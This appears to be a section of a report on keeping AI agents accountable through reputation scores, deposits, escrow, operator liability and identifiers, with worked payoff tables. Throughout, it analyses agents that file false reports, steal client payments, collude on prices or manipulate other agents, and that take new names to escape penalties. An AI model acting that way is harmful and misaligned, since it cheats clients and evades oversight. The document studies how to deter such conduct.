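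These figures depend on another language model to judge who broke the rules. A more expensive model gave the same verdict for 81% to 89% of agents, and the original model tended to miss violations. Ye and Steinhardt also note that they didn't test attacks on the model that checks reports, and that real agents don't divide neatly into good and bad.

### If a removed agent can return

Ye and Steinhardt don't test re-entry, and they leave changing populations and temporary suspensions to future work. A removed agent earned nothing for the rest of the run. If removed agents could register again, removal would be temporary, as it is in the orchard. Re-entry would also let good agents recover from a mistaken removal.

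Reliability scores would be much less effective if agents could take new names. A new name starts with a score of 2/3, which a liar with three false reports would otherwise need 36 accurate reports to reach. A liar could take a new name after each false report and trigger a check every time. If the checking model wrongly confirmed 5% of false reports, 100 false reports would remove about five innocent agents.

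The system could start newcomers at 1/3, so that two of them would have to file reports to trigger a check. This is a form of dues in which newcomers give up influence instead of points. Honest newcomers would then find it harder to get help against an agent that exploited them, and an operator with two new names could still file both reports.

### How long a record should last

Chard and colleagues built Cairn, a public service where agents rate tools, data sources and other agents, to forget quickly. Every rating loses half its weight every three days. The score also stays close to the neutral value of 0.5 when there is little evidence. If n is the total weight of the remaining ratings and μ is an estimate of quality based on them, the score is

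cμ + (1 − c)/2, where c = n/(n + 3)

An unrated agent scores 0.5 with a confidence of zero, so other agents can distinguish it from one with many mixed ratings. One rating of the lowest possible value reduces a new agent's score only to 0.46. Ten such ratings at once reduce it to 0.18, but with no further ratings it recovers to 0.28 after three days and 0.48 after twelve. An offender that can wait two weeks therefore hardly needs a new name, though a new name would restore its score to 0.5 immediately.

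Forgetting ratings quickly is less risky if others keep checking. In Cairn's simulations, agents that behaved well and then turned bad lost their good scores before the run ended in 95% of cases. They got little work while their ratings were low. As those ratings faded, they gradually got work again, but each return exposed somebody to another failure, which earned them bad ratings again.

Refusing all contact with low-scoring agents worked badly. On a scale where 1 means that the system flags every liar and nobody else, detection was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they favoured high scorers. It fell to 0.07 when they dealt only with agents above a fixed score and confidence level, because nobody collected new evidence about the rest. A new agent would also be refused, since its confidence level is zero. Ratings became useless once dishonest raters were about as numerous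 as honest ones, which an operator could arrange by using enough names.

The trade-off between forgiveness and deterrence is easier to calculate in Clark and colleagues' good-standing scheme. Suppose players stay for another round with probability 0.99, and each round 1% of those in good standing lose it through a recording mistake. The table uses the usual payoffs, under which a defector gains 1, so punishment deters defection if the expected loss is at least 1.

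| Rounds in bad standing | Expected loss for an offender | Players in bad standing by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.9% |
| 10 | 8.7 | 8.7% |
| 50 | 28 | 28% |
| Rest of its stay | 50 | 50% |

Two rounds of punishment are enough here, and a permanent mark would put half the population in bad standing even though nobody deliberately defected. Longer punishments make sense when many offences go unrecorded. If only one offence in five were recorded, the group would need six rounds, which would keep about 5.5% of players in bad standing by mistake.

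A threshold for the number of offences raises the same problem. Under the rule that excuses fewer than K defections, almost every long-lived player is eventually punished if K is low, because mistakes accumulate, while a high K lets a player with a clean record defect several times without being punished.

Easy name changes limit how long a record can usefully last. In the population above, suppose the group collects one round of dues from every newcomer, so an offender who returns under a new name loses about 2 points. An offender who would otherwise lose 8.7 points over ten rounds in bad standing does better to take a new name. Extending punishment beyond two rounds therefore adds no deterrence unless the group also increases the loss from re-entry. Honest members marked by mistake have the same reason to change their names, and those who don't are punished for the full ten rounds.

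## Deposits, contracts and accountable operators

Taking a new name lets an offender escape a bad record, but it doesn't let the offender recover a deposit held by someone else. A group can also build the penalty into the transaction, or impose it on the operator, who remains after the agent is gone.

### How large a deposit has to be

Suppose an agent handles a payment of 100 units for a client. It earns a fee of 6 for honest work but could steal 70 instead. A new identity costs 5, and clients trust it as fully as the old one, so a thief loses no future business. Without a deposit, theft earns 70 − 5 = 65. If the thief also forfeits a stake S, honest work is at least as profitable when

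70 − 5 − S ≤ 6

so the stake must be at least 59.

This assumes that someone always detects the theft. If the chance of detection is p, and an undetected thief keeps its name and its stake, the expected loss is p(S + 5). That loss must be at least 64, the difference between stealing 70 and earning 6, so S must be at least 64/p − 5.

| Chance of detection | Smallest stake that deters theft |
|---|---|
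| 100% | 59 |
| 80% | 75 |
| 50% | 123 |
| 20% | 315 |
| 10% | 635 |

If the chance of detection is below about 61%, the stake has to be larger than the whole payment.

Mistaken forfeits raise the required stake further. Suppose honest agents lose their stake and name in 2% of jobs. If thieves lose theirs 50% of the time, the stake must be about 128, and an honest agent loses an average of 2.7 of its fee of 6. If thieves lose theirs only 20% of the time, the stake must be about 351. An honest agent then loses an average of 7.1, which is more than the fee, so no honest agent would accept the work. With these payoffs, a deposit is workable only if a thief is at least about 12 times as likely to forfeit it as an honest agent.

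The stake must also cover everything the agent could steal at once. An agent with ten such clients could steal 700 while staking only 59. The stake must stay locked until the victim has had time to notice the theft. If the agent could otherwise earn 10% a year on the money, locking up 59 units for 30 days costs about 0.5, but locking up 315 costs about 2.6, more than two-fifths of the fee.

### When a good reputation makes theft more tempting

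In most markets a new name attracts less business than an established one, so a thief loses more than its deposit. Gatta and colleagues model this loss, and the example above uses their baseline figures multiplied by 100.

An agent's reputation in their model has a level, which is how well clients rate the agent, and a maturity, which is how much evidence supports the rating. Both run from 0 to 1. In the numerical examples, the agent's business is 100 × √(level × maturity). An agent with a level of 0.9 gets 90 units of business if its maturity is also 0.9, but only 19 if its maturity is 0.04. A new identity starts at 0.01 on both measures and gets 1 unit.

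Each period, the agent either works honestly or cashes in. Honest work earns 6% of its business, and the agent can spend some of this on better service to improve its rating. Cashing in earns 70% of its business at once, but the agent then pays 5 to restart as a newcomer.

A better reputation gives the agent more to lose and also more to steal. If reputations change very slowly and there is no stake, the discount factor γ determines which effect is larger. Each unit of business is worth 0.7 to a thief and 0.06/(1 − γ) to an agent that stays honest forever. At γ = 0.95, honest work is worth 1.2 per unit, so a better reputation makes theft less attractive. At γ = 0.9, it is worth only 0.6, so a better reputation makes theft more attractive.

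The next table works this out at γ = 0.9 for the limiting case in which a reputation changes only when the agent restarts.

| Business entrusted to the agent | Value of honest work | Value of theft followed by honest work as a newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 9.5 |
| 45 | 27 | 27 |
| 90 | 54 | 58.5 |

An impatient agent with 20 units of business stays honest, but one with 90 steals, even though it will never regain that business. A more patient agent with 90 units (γ = 0.95) would stay honest, because it would expect 108 from honest work and about 59 from theft. Reputation therefore fails to deter impatient agents when clients trust them most.

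A deposit can close the gap. Gatta and colleagues set the deposit as a fixed share of the agent's business. If locking up a unit costs the agent 0.03 a period, their formula implies that at γ = 0.9 a deposit of about 8% is enough to keep even the busiest agent honest in the limiting case. If future business played no part, the deposit would have to be about 61%. Most of the deterrence therefore comes from the lost reputation, provided a newcomer can't quickly rebuild it.

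An honest agent pays to keep its deposit locked up in every period, whereas a thief forfeits the deposit once. At γ = 0.95, paying 0.055 a period for each unit locked up adds up to 1.1, more than the unit is worth. A larger stake can then make theft more tempting for agents with a lot of business. Gatta and colleagues prove that, in the limiting case, this never turns an honest agent into a thief as long as honest work remains profitable after the cost of the stake. They leave larger stakes to future work but suspect that these could be self-defeating.

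Deposits can also lower the quality of honest work. Good service brings in more business later, but if more business requires a larger deposit, the agent gains less from it and puts in less effort. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents theft. Paying interest on deposits, or accepting assets with few other uses, would also reduce the burden.

They also find that theft is generally profitable in fewer situations when the thief has to restart under a new name than when it keeps its old name with a lower rating. Suppose each period's feedback makes up a tenth of an agent's rating. An agent with 90 units of business that steals and keeps its name still has about 86 in the next period, because its long record outweighs one theft. If it had to restart, it would have 1 unit. Rating systems that average over a long history can therefore protect an offender better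 than a new name does.

The model assumes that a thief always forfeits its stake and that ratings contain no random errors. It also leaves out operators that praise themselves under several names, which would help them rebuild a reputation faster.

### Penalties inside the transaction

Escrow works even between agents that will never meet again, because a third party holds the payment until the work is done. A provider that doesn't deliver goes unpaid, whether or not anyone remembers the job afterwards. In ERC-8183, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain described by Gatta and colleagues, the client locks up the payment, the provider submits its work, and an evaluator either releases the money or returns it to the client.

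Contracts can set penalties for both sides. Suppose a contract for the usual prisoner's dilemma makes a lone defector pay 1.5 of its 3 units to its partner, who got 0, leaving each with 1.5. Cooperating then earns 2 rather than 1.5 against a cooperator, and 1.5 rather than 1 against a defector. Cooperation is better by 0.5 whatever the partner does, regardless of the continuation probability δ. Contracts also did well in Tewolde and colleagues' comparison of mechanisms.

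A memoryless instance can follow such a contract if the terms are in its context. But the 1.5 must be locked up before the game, or a defector could disappear without paying it.

Somebody must also establish what happened. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that moves funds when set conditions are met, can do this if everything relevant happens on the blockchain. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that many agreements depend on outside facts, such as the condition of a building, and the program needs a reliable source for these. An evaluator has to decide whether work is good enough. A provider that expects to be paid 10 units for worthless work could offer the evaluator almost all of it as a bribe, so the evaluator needs a reputation or deposit to lose, or an employer who can dismiss it.

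Courts can enforce ordinary contracts only against people and organisations, because AI agents are not legal entities. It is unclear whether language models respond reliably to the threat of a lawsuit. Chan and colleagues also consider building a commitment into an agent's weights, but note that the user could escape it by shutting the agent down.

Escrow can't cover a loss larger than the amount it holds, or one that appears after the money has been paid out. If a provider gets 10 units for code with a hidden flaw, and the flaw costs the client 1,000 two months later, the escrow has nothing left to return. Escrow also doesn't protect outsiders. Two sellers' agents could sign a contract to keep prices high, and reliable enforcement would make that agreement work better.

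Some harm can be undone instead. Chan and colleagues propose rollbacks, which reverse an agent's actions, as banks reverse fraudulent payments. Two users could agree in advance to cancel a deal if an independent monitor found that one agent had manipulated the other. Rollbacks can't reverse a physical injury, and users who can easily cancel mistakes have less reason to supervise their agents. Making users pay part of the cost, as insurers do, would preserve some of their incentive to supervise.

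### Holding the operator responsible

An operator remembers penalties that its agents forget. It can reconfigure or withdraw the agents in response, or retrain them if it controls their weights.

Punishing operators can also deter misconduct that is rarely traced. At δ = 0.8, permanent punishment deters a single agent only if the agent is caught at least 25% of the time. If an operator runs 50 agents and partners stop cooperating with all of them after catching one, the operator stands to lose 200, or 4 per agent. A 0.5% chance of being caught is then enough to outweigh one agent's gain of 1. If all 50 defect at once, the operator gains 50, but partners need to catch only one of them, so a chance of about 0.6% per agent is enough.

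Such a rule also harms clients of the other 49 agents, who lose services that worked well, and it gives a competitor a strong reason to frame one agent to ruin all of them. An operator can escape the rule if nobody knows which agents it runs.

At present, even the operator's own records may not show investigators whether a person or an agent was responsible for an action. Many people let an agent log in with their password. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, warns that the agent's actions then look exactly like the person's in every log.

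### What an identifier should attach to

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose giving each instance of an AI system (roughly one chat session) an identifier. The first part of the identifier names the system and the second part names the instance. The identifier comes with information such as safety documents, past incidents, and links to any instance that created this one or that it created.

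They illustrate the links with a scam. A user tells an agent to make fraudulent phone calls, and it creates sub-agents at several companies to share the work. The telephone service records each sub-agent's identifier. When victims complain, investigators follow the links back to the first agent, and the company running it can identify the user. The user could break the chain by copying text by hand from one instance to another, or by using a company that doesn't issue identifiers. The telephone service could then refuse calls from agents without identifiers.

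Under this proposal, a saved session keeps its identifier when the user reopens it, so a pause doesn't erase its record. A fine-tuned model gets a new system identifier with a link to the old one. But a new session also gets a new identifier, so identifying instances doesn't by itself prevent a fresh start.

| Identifier attaches to | What others can do | How an offender can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
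| Instance | Stop or block one running copy and trace its sub-agents | Start another instance |
| Model version | Warn users about a faulty model or have it repaired | Switch to another model |
| Account | Keep a record or deposit through restarts | Open another account |
| Operator | Fine or sue a person or company, or exclude all its agents | Use a borrowed identity or a shell company |

Penalizing a model version would also penalize every other customer who uses that model, and a penalized instance may stop running within a minute. Investigators need to identify the instance to establish what happened, but a penalty must fall on the operator or a funded account to last.

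*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that records a digital fingerprint of the model, checks whether the agent behaves as that model should, gives the agent its own cryptographic key and ties the key to a responsible person for a limited time. The key distinguishes copies of the same model, which the fingerprint can't do. The behaviour check is meant to catch an operator that registers a safe model and secretly runs another.

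Identity also differs from permission. In Flanagan (2026), *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, an identity specialist notes that knowing which software made a request helps little in deciding whether to allow it. A service may need proof that someone authorised a purchase, but not that person's name.

### What is in use and what is still a draft

Companies can already give their own agents separate identities. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US standards institute NIST, recommends two established systems for this. SPIFFE gives running software an identity it can prove, and OAuth 2.0 lets a user grant limited access without sharing a password. The post says consumers' agents are harder to identify because a business may be unable to tell them from people.

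Some of the blockchain tools are also running. Since May 2025, software has been able to pay for data and services through a protocol called x402. ERC-8004, proposed in August 2025, provides the public agent registries mentioned earlier, one each for identity, feedback and outside checks. But Gatta and colleagues stress that an ERC-8004 entry shows which blockchain address controls an agent, not which person or company is behind it. An operator can therefore abandon one entry and create another.

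Much of the rest is at an earlier stage, as the table shows.

| Project | Purpose | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 and SPIFFE | Limited permissions and software identities | In use |
| x402 | Payments by software | In use |
| ERC-8004 | Public registries of agents | Proposed standard with running registries |
| ERC-8183 | Escrow for agents' work | Draft |
| AIMS and two proposals called AAuth | Identity and permissions for agents | Drafts |
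| FIDO's work on agents | Login credentials tied to a user's identity | Early work |
| Agent Name Service | Finding agents | Published design |
| NIST's project on agent identity | Showing how to apply existing standards | Draft concept paper and blog posts |

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, is working on AIMS. Flanagan (2026) explains in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* that two groups independently chose the name AAuth for different designs. One would extend OAuth, and the other is now contributing to work at the OpenID Foundation. The Agent Name Service is part of a security framework by Huang and colleagues. According to Ramil and colleagues, that framework relies on outside issuers to vouch for an agent's model and can't confirm which model is running.

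In February 2026, NIST published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), for a project that would let a company trace an agent's act to the person who gave it permission. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The law firm Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* notes that the project doesn't aim to cover outside agents from untrusted sources, though later versions might. The current version therefore leaves out unknown agents that cheat and return under new names.

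Governments face the same gap internally. According to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), an official said in August that the US government had no unified system for identifying AI agents across its agencies.

### Objections and replies

Deposits and identity checks favour large operators. If detection is certain, then with the figures used above, an operator with 10 units to deposit could handle payments of up to about 23, while a richer competitor could handle larger ones. People who run their own agents may also have no company to issue an identifier, so services that require one would shut them out. Chan and colleagues suggest issuing identifiers automatically, as Let's Encrypt does with security certificates for websites. They would also let agents without identifiers use most services, perhaps at a slower rate, and reserve strict requirements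 for activities such as large payments. This would help small operators, but an identifier that anyone can get automatically is also easy to replace. For high-value work, an insurer could provide the deposit in return for a premium, and would then have a reason to check how carefully the operator works.

Identifiers can expose the people whom agents serve. Flanagan describes someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. A record of that request reveals far more than a record of a visit to an airline's website. A trusted intermediary could protect the person by holding their identity and disclosing it only when there are legal grounds, much as internet providers do in criminal investigations. Someone could still break into the intermediary's records, or a government could force it to reveal names.

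Offenders can also steal or rent identities. An operator about to leave a market no longer needs its good name and may sell it cheaply to someone who plans to cheat. If a deposit has to stay with the name, the seller will want at least the deposit's value. Theft is harder to address because the penalty falls on an innocent owner. NIST recommends credentials that expire quickly and work only for the software that received them. Chan and colleagues say investigators shouldn't treat an identifier as conclusive evidence, since people falsely accused may lack the expertise to show that the system failed.

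Liability can lead operators to reduce the risk of harm even if they can't foresee everything an agent will do and never learn why it fails. Suppose an agent earns 6 a job but causes a loss of 1,000 in 1% of jobs. An operator that must pay for the damage loses an average of 4 a job and will withdraw the agent. If a safety check costs 2 a job and cuts the risk to 0.1%, the operator can run the agent with the check and make an average of 3 a job.

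This reasoning fails if the operator can't pay. An operator with only 100 units to lose makes 5 per job without the check and 3.9 with it, so it leaves the check out. Compulsory insurance or a larger deposit would restore the incentive. Asking a person to approve every action is a weaker solution. NIST warns that people who get too many requests start to approve them without thinking.

Even a perfect identifier doesn't ensure punishment. If an operator takes 1 unit from each of 1,000 people, and pursuing a claim costs 5 units, no victim has a financial reason to act. This is second-order free-riding again, and whether anyone can overcome it depends on the setting. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that one organisation governs, shared platforms with agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A single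 organisation can switch off any of its agents, and a platform can exclude a member. In an open environment, there may be nobody with both the power and the duty to respond.

Supervisors may also neglect their work. Chan and colleagues cite TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that websites with TrustARC's certification were less trustworthy than those without it.

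Forfeited deposits could pay for enforcement. If a victim who proved a theft received 10 units from the thief's deposit, filing a claim would be worthwhile even if it cost 5. The reward would also encourage false claims, so claimants might have to put up a deposit too. That would discourage victims who are poor or lack clear proof.
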